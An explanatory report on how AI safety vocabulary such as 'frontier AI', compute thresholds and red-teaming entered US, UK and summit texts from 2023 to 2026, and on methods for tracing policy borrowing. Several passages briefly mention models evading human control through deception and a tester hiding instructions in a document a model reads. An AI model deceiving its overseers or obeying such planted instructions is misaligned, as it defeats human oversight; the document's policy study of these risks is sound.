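# How AI safety concepts entered government texts, 2023–2025, and which survived

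## The AI safety community, its vocabulary and the government texts of 2023–2026

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems might cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Until about 2022 it was a small research field with little influence on law. In 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made the technology famous, officials in Washington, London and other capitals began to write orders and declarations about powerful AI models, taking much of their vocabulary from the field. They borrowed the phrase "frontier AI", thresholds of computing power, tests for dangerous capabilities, testing before release, and company policies that tie stronger models to stronger safeguards. In January 2025 a new US administration revoked the most important American text among these. Some of the ideas entered state law, and some returned to federal policy in 2026 under other names.

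An idea can survive in official documents as a word, or its function (the job the idea did) can survive under a different word, and either can keep or lose its legal force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had a category called the "dual-use foundation model", for models that could pose serious security risks. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 does not contain the term, but it restores part of the function with a category for models with advanced hacking ability. Cooperation is voluntary for developers of these models, so the new category has less legal force than the old one.

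### Who belonged to the community in early 2023

The AI safety community is a loose label for the researchers, institutes, funders and company staff who work on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its members disagree about a good deal, but according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, many of them believe that shaping the effects of advanced AI on society is a top global priority.

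Several of the AI safety community's policy researchers worked at universities or had recently left them. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, which the university closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of that institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In California, a small team called ARC Evals tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could act autonomously and evade control. The team later became a separate organisation, METR. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

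Those three companies had their own safety and policy teams, and people moved easily between them and the institutes. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, had gone to DeepMind, and Jade Leung had gone from GovAI to OpenAI. Much of the non-profits' money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the industry and its outside critics were never clearly separate.

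This helps explain why company and non-profit authors so often wrote together. Two papers from 2023, one on evaluating models for extreme risks and one on regulating frontier AI, each had authors from rival companies and from non-profits. The companies held the models, so outsiders needed their permission, and usually their help, to find out what an unreleased system could do. The non-profits had people with time to think about regulation, and their names made a proposal look less like lobbying. Former colleagues also kept working together. Joint authorship makes it harder to trace an idea into law, because a proposal in such a paper may have begun as research, as company practice or as a company's preferred form of regulation.

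Many people who worked on the harms of AI were outside this community, notably researchers on discrimination, privacy and labour. Biden's order, formally titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), reflects their concerns as well as the safety community's. The first of its eight principles concerns safety and security, and others cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

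### Foundation models, FLOP and red-teaming

A foundation model is a model that a developer trains once on very broad data and that the developer or others can then adapt to many tasks. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Researchers at Stanford introduced the term in 2021. "Frontier AI" is narrower and means the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, though some definitions add that the models could be dangerous. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, points out that writers often use such terms interchangeably. Loose usage matters more in a statute than in an essay, because a statute's definitions determine who has duties, and a court may give an undefined term its ordinary meaning instead of the experts' one.

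The Biden administration's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" shows how officials turned a research term into a legal one. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and be useful across many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The White House gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Safety researchers, and few other people, had long worried about the last of these. A model with a dangerous ability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from reaching that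 ability.

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The total number of these operations used in training is a rough measure of how much computation went into a model. American texts repeatedly use the figure 10^26. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so ten thousand of them running at peak speed would need about 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach that total. Real chips run well below their peak, so training would take most of a year.

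The abbreviation causes confusion because engineers also use "FLOPS" for operations per second, which is a speed. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains the training thresholds as operations per second, when they are totals. The United States did use a speed threshold in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise that limit six times within a decade as ordinary machines caught up, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. A total can also go out of date if developers learn to get more ability from less computation.

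Red-teaming comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. In AI it means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully or to expose its flaws. A tester might disguise a request for a weapon recipe as fiction, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. Biden's order defines the term broadly, covering discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse, so the work of both a bias researcher and a weapons expert could count.

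### The adopted texts in order of date

An adopted text is a document that a government has issued, signed or enacted, as opposed to a bill or a draft. These texts vary in legal force. A statute can bind companies directly and lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order instructs US federal agencies on the president's behalf. It can affect companies only through powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Summit declarations and company pledges have no legal force, though a broken pledge may embarrass whoever made it.

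| Date | Text | What it did | Legal force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies promised safety testing before release, among other things | None | The companies promised to keep to them until regulation covered the same ground |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Set federal work on AI safety in motion; required reports from developers of the largest models | Bound agencies, and some companies through existing law | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
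| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU recognised serious risks from frontier AI | None | Later summits turned to other themes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks | None | States later wrote a similar duty into law |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Ordered a review of everything agencies had done under 14110 | Binds agencies | Led to the AI Action Plan |
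| February 2025 | Paris statement | Some 60 signatories endorsed "inclusive and sustainable" AI | None | The US and UK declined to sign |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Recommended deregulation, and also testing of frontier models | None by itself; guides agencies | Still the administration's main AI strategy in mid-2026 |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks | Statute | In effect since January 2026 |
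| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Sets similar duties | Statute | Amended in March 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Set up early government access to the most capable models | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Agencies finished the framework in August 2026; still unpublished in mid-October |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Adds compulsory outside audits to similar duties | Statute | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

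Sources give different dates for New York's law because Governor Kathy Hochul signed two versions. She signed the first on 19 December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature, as Andrews reported for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The changes brought the law close to California's. Illinois followed on 6 July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies its law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

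Governors signed all three state laws in the table after the federal government had turned against this kind of regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since the big developers operate in all three states. That standard may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a Senate draft described that September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override them and give the federal government new powers. Outside the United States, the main binding text is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which in CSIS's comparison covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

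### The shift of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order as the fifty-ninth of 78 items it revokes. Its opening paragraph attacks "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and mentions diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not AI. Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American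 "dominance". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), complained more bluntly of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It also wrongly credits the revocation to the second order, an error that Trump's letter to Congress corrected in March 2025. These documents objected to Biden's order on grounds of cost, control and ideology, but none argues that the weapons and hacking risks it listed were unreal.

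That silence allowed some of the earlier work to continue. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", as TIME reported, and to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. But the same plan also called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, according to CSIS, which counted the word "security" 55 times in the plan. The US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body set up under Biden, continued testing after it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

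The British and French governments changed emphasis in different directions. France hosted the third international AI summit in February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, had been called the AI Safety Summit. President Macron used the Paris summit to promote investment, and the closing statement focused on access, sustainability and the public interest. Britain declined to sign, partly because its officials thought the statement did not address national security enough. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, shifted its focus to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and removed bias and free speech from its remit. The institute kept its core job of testing frontier models.

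In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave access to only a limited group. According to CSIS, the announcement sharply increased the administration's concern about frontier AI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a process under which future models would reach the public only once "proven safe". The order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much weaker. Under it, developers may offer the government early access, and it states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a reversal. CSIS thought the administration was still firmly deregulatory, but only up to a point.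 The order's first paragraph, which refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", fits CSIS's reading better. On 12 June, however, the government used mandatory export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

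## How to show that a government text took an idea from research

On 7 September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Two months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by researchers from GovAI, several companies and other institutes, had defined "frontier AI". The timing suggests that officials took the idea from the researchers, but doesn't prove it. AI companies were also using the phrase that summer, and officials might have chosen it without reading the researchers or the companies. Political scientists have methods for answering such questions, and the competing definitions of frontier AI are a good test of them.

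### Four definitions from the summer of 2023

On 10 July Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarised the white paper for GovAI's website. They defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" with potential "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". In September the same sentence appeared word for word in news reports about the taskforce. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) printed it in quotation marks, without naming a source, on the day the taskforce was renamed. O'Callaghan (2023), in *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats*, used it 18 days later without quotation marks. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post about the history of that phrase, treats the sentence as the government's own.

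It may not be. The University of Birmingham and the news site BusinessCloud reused the government's press release at length, but neither version contains the sentence. A press officer could have put it in the notes for journalists, or a journalist could have looked up GovAI's definition.

The definition that the government certainly published is different. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting first published on 25 September, describes frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition leaves out danger, although much of the document is about it. The government's science office, GO-Science (2023), called this "the government's chosen definition".

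The most similar definition comes from industry. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a trade body. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large machine-learning systems that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

### Scoring shared wording

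Text-reuse software searches for passages that two documents share, allowing for small edits. The usual technique, local alignment, comes from biology, where researchers use it to find similar stretches of DNA. The program lines up the words of two texts, adds points for each match and subtracts points for each word replaced, added or left out. If the total would fall below zero, the program resets it to zero. A short shared passage can therefore score well even when the documents have nothing else in common.

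Here is part of the companies' definition beside the British government's. Each match scores 2 points, and each difference scores minus 1. Researchers choose these values themselves.

| Companies | Government | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| exceed | exceed | +2 | 2 |
| the | the | +2 | 4 |
| capabilities | capabilities | +2 | 6 |
| currently | (gap) | −1 | 5 |
| present | present | +2 | 7 |
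| in | in | +2 | 9 |
| the | today's | −1 | 8 |
| most | most | +2 | 10 |
| advanced | advanced | +2 | 12 |
| existing | (gap) | −1 | 11 |
| models | models | +2 | 13 |

The program would also find the words "can perform a wide variety of tasks" in both definitions. This passage scores 15 once the program includes the word "models" just before it. The two shared passages appear in opposite orders in the two definitions, so a method that compared the definitions strictly from start to finish would find only one of them.

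There is one more match, in an official text. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the taskforce's new name reflected its work on systems that "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". The white paper's introduction has "pose severe risks to public safety and global security", which differs by one word. The same scoring gives these results:

| Earlier text | Later text | Best score |
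|---|---|---|
| GovAI's summary | News reports about the taskforce | 40 |
| White paper | Ministers' statement on the renaming | 15 |
| Companies' announcement | Government's summit definition | 15 |
| GovAI's summary | Government's summit definition | 4 |

So the white paper probably influenced how ministers explained the name, while the government's formal definition is much nearer to the companies' one.

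Scholars developed this approach for legislation. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp note in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2014) that very few bills become law in the US Congress, but those that do often carry text from bills that failed. Their main case was the Affordable Care Act, which began as a seven-page bill about mortgage help for service personnel and grew to more than 900 pages (*Cracking the black box of lawmaking*, 2015). They compared the act section by section with other bills to find where its provisions came from. In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they call the absorbed proposals "hitchhikers" and conclude that crediting the law to the congressman who sponsored the original seven pages would be a mistake.

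In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied borrowing from outside the legislature. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a business-backed group, writes ready-made bills for US state legislators to introduce. Hertel-Fernandez assembled two datasets of these bills to study which lawmakers enacted them, and found that both ideology and resources mattered. In a summary for an LSE blog (2014), he reports that in 1995 states that spent less on their legislatures, and whose legislators spent less time on policy, were much more likely to enact ALEC's bills. He notes that a single year of data can't rule out other differences between states. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin later used automated comparison in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, drawing on nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals.

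Those studies had an advantage that students of AI policy lack, because ALEC writes its bills for legislators to copy. A leaked draft that matches a later law leaves little doubt about which was written first. Officials who like a research paper's argument will usually put the idea into their own words, so the software will find no match. It can also flag misleading matches, because laws are full of stock phrases that aren't evidence of influence. *Text as Policy* reports three tests of whether reused text in US state bills indicates similar policy, but bills with similar policy don't necessarily share an origin.

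### Collections of AI laws

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. Its entry for Biden's order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), has the full text and tags for nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies. Editors have marked the order as defunct and as applying mainly to government, not to the private sector. That description of its scope is accurate, but a researcher who filtered by it would miss the order's reporting duties for AI companies. A second editor has not yet checked the tags.

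Labels like these help a researcher find every law that mentions, say, model evaluations, but they don't record where the legislators got the idea. The same is true of a recent attempt to analyse AI policy by computer. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly proposals emphasise five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. One of its measures, cosine similarity, compares how often words occur in two documents and ignores word order. Documents that use words in identical proportions score 1, and documents with no words in common score 0. A bill and a research paper could score highly because both discuss biological weapons at length, even if they don't share a sentence. Cosine similarity is therefore fine for measuring emphasis, which is the paper's aim, but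 it is poor evidence of borrowing.

### How much a match proves

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. For a shared passage it can take this form:

odds of borrowing after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of the match if someone borrowed ÷ chance of the match if nobody did)

GovAI's summary and the news reports share a sentence of twenty words. The probabilities in this example are illustrative. If borrowing and independent invention seem equally likely at first, the odds are 1 to 1. People who borrow often reword, so the chance of an exact match might be 20% if someone borrowed. If nobody did, 0.1% is a generous estimate, since even the white paper words its own definition in several ways. Dividing 20% by 0.1% gives 200, so the odds of borrowing rise to 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. A sceptic who began at 10% would end at about 96%. Somebody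 almost certainly copied GovAI, but the calculation doesn't show whether it was the government or a journalist.

The summit definition is harder, because there are more than two explanations for its likeness to the companies' one. Again with illustrative numbers:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of such a match | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials adapted the companies' definition | 20% | 10% | 48.5% |
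| Both adapted an older text or a common usage | 20% | 10% | 48.5% |
| Officials wrote theirs independently | 60% | 0.2% | 3% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled to add up to 100%. Independent invention goes from the most likely explanation to a very unlikely one. The other two remain equally likely because the match is equally probable under both. More matching text would not separate them, so a different kind of evidence is needed. The British government provided some when it wrote that its wording drew on several "existing definitions used by various civil society and corporate actors", which acknowledges borrowing but does not name a specific source.

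### Process tracing

Process tracing means searching a single case for evidence predicted by one explanation but not by its rivals. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for such evidence.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less likely but can't confirm it or rule it out. For example, the taskforce got its new name two months after the white paper, which fits borrowing from researchers, but also six weeks after the companies founded their forum, which fits borrowing from the companies.

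A hoop test is one that a true explanation has to pass. Failing it nearly rules an explanation out, but passing it adds little support. If officials took an idea from a paper, they must have been able to see the paper before they wrote. The white paper passes this test as a source for the taskforce, because it was public in July and one of its authors, Divya Siddarth, was about to join the taskforce on secondment, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) in its first progress report. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 lists models that evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", and the white paper has a list with almost the same phrase. But the latest version of the paper is from 7 November, eight days after the order, so the phrase could in principle have been copied from the order. The July introduction, in the copy that the Center for a New American Security posted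 under the names of Anderljung, Barnhart and Korinek (2023), already gives "evading human control" as an example of a dangerous capability. The general idea therefore passes the test, but the longer phrase passes only if it appears in a version from before the order.

A citation can be a smoking gun, meaning evidence that confirms an explanation if found but doesn't refute it if missing. The glossary in the UK government's summit document credits its definition of foundation models to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which settles where officials got it. Without the credit, they might still have taken it from Stanford.

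The strongest evidence, called doubly decisive, confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A drafting file for the summit definition would do this if it held every version and the emails in which officials discussed their sources. Governments seldom release such files within a few years, so most claims about AI policy have to rest on several weaker pieces of evidence.

### Rival explanations

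A government text and a paper may share wording because both took it from an earlier source, and this alternative is the easiest to miss. Biden's order defines a dual-use foundation model partly as one that "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that the model learns from raw data without human labels. The white paper has nearly the same words in a footnote, but the footnote is a quotation from the Stanford researchers who introduced the term "foundation model". The White House could have taken the words from the Stanford work rather than from the white paper. Any search for a source therefore has to check at least where the first match got its wording.

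Researchers and officials may also both have taken an idea from industry, which is hard to rule out when company staff co-wrote the paper. Anderljung and colleagues had co-authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and all three companies were involved in the forum that published its own definition three weeks later. GovAI warns in its summary that the company authors might bias the paper towards company interests. Where possible, one should check whether company documents used the idea before the research paper did.

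Officials may also have reached an idea on their own. They read the same news and tried the same chatbots as researchers, and some worries, such as hackers using AI, are obvious. Short phrases are especially weak evidence of borrowing. Making Science Public traced "frontier technology" back to 1955 and found "frontier AI" in a *China Daily* report of March 2018, where it meant advanced research and did not suggest danger. An unusual concern, such as models deceiving their overseers, is better evidence, because officials probably got it from safety researchers.

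The last kind of evidence is what people say about who deserves credit. In Lawfare, a site on law and national security, people who wrote the white paper said that they "introduced the term" for highly capable and potentially dangerous models. The 2018 examples show that they did not coin the phrase, though they may have been the first to give it that definition. Jack Stilgoe, who studies responsible innovation, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", as part of an argument that industry had set the summit's agenda. The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for a source, and said that the earliest proper definition he could find was in the white paper. Advocates gain from exaggerating their influence, and opponents who want to show that a policy is captured gain from exaggerating it too, so claims from either group need a dated document to support them.

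### Why officials listen to some experts

Two older theories help explain when borrowing is likely. The first is the epistemic community, a term the political scientist Peter Haas popularised in 1992. It means a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Governments turn to such a network when they face something they don't understand. The standard example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

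Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the theory to AI three years before the events of 2023. He used "AI community" broadly, to include ethics researchers and employees who protested against military contracts. From the academic literature he took five conditions under which experts tend to persuade:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent
- the experts have access to decision-makers
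- respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit with how institutions already work
- policy is at an early or technical stage
- the experts are more credible and united than their opponents.

Belfield thought that AI researchers met these conditions in 2020, but that their influence might shrink as the subject grew familiar and partisan.

Britain in 2023 fits both the theory and what Hertel-Fernandez found about legislators with few resources well. Ian Hogarth, chairman of the Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote in its report that the responsible department employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. Within 11 weeks he had hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. A government that needs outsiders to evaluate AI will probably pick up some of their vocabulary.

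John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts more weight on timing. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and that policy changes when they briefly come together. In these moments, which he called policy windows, advocates with a proposal ready can push it through. ChatGPT made powerful AI an urgent problem, researchers had proposals ready, and O'Callaghan reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was keen to raise Britain's standing in the world.

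If Haas is right, ideas should survive a change of government for as long as the experts and their allies hold official posts, whereas Kingdon's account suggests that ideas will fade once the politics turns against them. Events in the United States in 2025 give each theory some support. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, but the federal testing body continued under a new name. Neither theory can show that a particular text borrowed from a particular paper, but both help in judging how likely borrowing is before reading the documents, which is the starting probability in Bayes' rule.

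### Word, function and force

Showing where an idea came from does not show whether it survived. A well-documented borrowing can be dropped under the next president, and a proposal can become law even after all trace of who wrote it is lost. Three tests help establish whether an idea survived.

The word survives if a current adopted text uses it. This test is the easiest to apply and the easiest to read too much into, because a term can stay while its meaning changes. GovAI's July 2023 definition of "frontier AI" included an element of danger, which the British government's September definition left out.

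Identifying an idea's function means asking who had to do what, for which models, and when. The function survives if a later text assigns the same job, even under another name, and partly survives if the job covers fewer models or risks. Sometimes the word remains but the function is lost. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for laws built on a technical category that doesn't match, or no longer matches, the problem legislators meant to address.

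Force is the legal effect, meaning who can compel whom and what happens to someone who refuses. It can rise as well as fall. At Seoul in 2024, AI companies only promised to publish safety frameworks, but California law now requires large developers to publish them.

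## "Frontier AI": from a 2023 white paper to summit declarations

Before 2023, "frontier AI" was a loose phrase for advanced research. Brigitte Nerlich, who writes the blog Making Science Public, searched the news database Nexis and the academic database Scopus for early uses. The phrase began to appear in the news around 2018. In April 2018, *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus had only nine articles containing the phrase, the earliest a 2019 paper by Chinese researchers about AI in medicine. The paper called for ethical guidelines for hospitals, but it used "frontier" to mean new. Nerlich's search was informal and she asks for more research, but none of the early examples she quotes uses the phrase for a dangerous kind of model.

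### The white paper's definition

Anderljung and colleagues changed the meaning of "frontier" in July 2023, when they defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe ...". They gave four examples: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

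*Frontier AI Regulation* did not treat any model then in use as this dangerous. It said "could" so that rules would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do, and it based the case for them on three problems. The first is unexpected capabilities. A developer trains a language model to predict the next piece of text, and abilities emerge that nobody planned or thought to test for. The second is that once a model is in use, often inside many other companies' products, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. The third is proliferation. Models can spread quickly, and someone who has a copy may be able to get around the safeguards.

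The first problem also explains what the definition leaves out. The paper describes a drug-discovery system that researchers told to look for poisons. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The definition excludes this system because it did only one narrow thing and the harm was foreseeable. The paper suggests that more targeted rules would suit such systems better.

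"Frontier AI Regulation" stated that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use. As a starting point, it suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art, which officials might identify by the computation used in training. The paper treated being the most advanced as a sign that a model might be dangerous.

### The British government's definition

The British government's Foundation Model Taskforce began in April 2023 with £100 million. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government's announcement of its chairman, covered both safety research and the "extraordinary opportunities" of foundation models. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to put risk first, as ministers made clear in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Hogarth argued in the taskforce's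 progress report that a neutral body had to test the models, or companies would be "marking their own homework". The term "frontier" therefore entered government along with the task of officially testing the most advanced models.

The UK government's October discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023), used the government's September definition, which does not include danger as a criterion. The paper counted the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as frontier AI. It excluded AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the image generator DALL·E 3, because neither could do as wide a range of tasks. However, *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, an explainer the Centre for Future Generations published a week after the summit, listed DALL·E 3 as frontier AI.

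The British government had in effect turned the white paper's clue into the definition. Which models it covers depends on what "today" means in "today's most advanced models". If it means the day someone applies the definition, the threshold rises as models advance. If it means autumn 2023, the threshold stays at about the level of GPT-4, and almost every serious model eventually meets it. The table applies both readings to three hypothetical models.

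| Imaginary model | Frontier AI under the white paper? | Under the British definition, if "today" moves? | Under the British definition, if "today" is autumn 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model of 2026, if tests could prove it harmless | No | Yes | Yes |
| A leading model of 2023 that turns out to help novices make weapons, but that newer models have overtaken | Yes | No | Yes |
| A cheap, harmless model of 2026 that outperforms everything from 2023 | No | No | Yes |

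The most worrying of these is the weapons model that has been overtaken. It doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better model, and an older model has had more time to spread.

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), written by the UK government's own scientists, says that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, not from how many tasks it can do as well as a human. The passage is about artificial general intelligence, but the point also raises a difficulty for a definition that requires a model to be good at many kinds of task.

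Leaving danger out of the definition had advantages too. To apply the white paper's definition, an official must judge how dangerous a model could become. Nobody in 2023 knew how to do that reliably, and the developer can dispute the answer. It is much easier to agree that a model is among the best. Governments that doubted the catastrophic risks could also sign a text about frontier AI without conceding that it was dangerous. But politicians can later keep using the term without mentioning the risks.

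### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, governments put the term "frontier AI" into an international text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its definition follows the British one but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The definition therefore includes danger again, but only for narrow systems, so the system that found the poisons might now count as frontier AI. A general-purpose model counts if it is advanced enough, whether or not it is dangerous.

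The signatories warned of deliberate misuse of general-purpose models and of losing control over models that don't follow human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also wrote that the models' capabilities were hard to predict because nobody fully understood them. The declaration covers the first two of the white paper's three problems, unpredictable capabilities and misuse, but omits the third, proliferation.

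The declaration assigned developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that the summit's results included a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the launch of the British AI Safety Institute.

Six months later, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) mentioned frontier AI in only one sentence. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the EU recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and noted the safety commitments that companies had just made. They didn't define the term. China and India, which had both joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign this one.

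The next day's ministerial statement was more ambitious, and 27 countries and the EU signed it, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers promised to work out at what point a frontier model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The white paper had left this question open, saying it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

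### Paris and New Delhi

The word "frontier" occurs eight times in the Bletchley Declaration and twice in the Seoul one. It doesn't occur in the Paris statement of February 2025 (full text in Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) or the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026). Most of the risks associated with the term are also missing from these two later texts.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
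|---|---|---|---|
| Models singled out | "Frontier" AI | None | None |
| Worst outcome | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None given | None given |
| Misuse and loss of control | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Other risks and problems | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy | Information integrity, digital divides, market concentration, energy use | Security, demand for energy and natural resources |
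| Developers' role | Test models; be open about plans to limit harm | Nothing new; the text notes earlier voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Joint work | Research network on frontier AI safety | Platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools, examples and research |
| Supporters | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund on the embassy's list |

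*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to "AI safety" at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count seems to include the word "safe", since the exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only twice in the Paris statement, both times in a sentence praising the earlier summits. Elsewhere, that statement lists "safe" alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". A stricter count would show a sharper fall between Seoul and Paris.

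The British and the Americans seem to have had opposite reasons for not signing in Paris. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, found it hard to tell what in the text the government objected to. The complaint makes more sense as one about omissions, because the text no longer included the security risks on which Britain had built the Bletchley summit.

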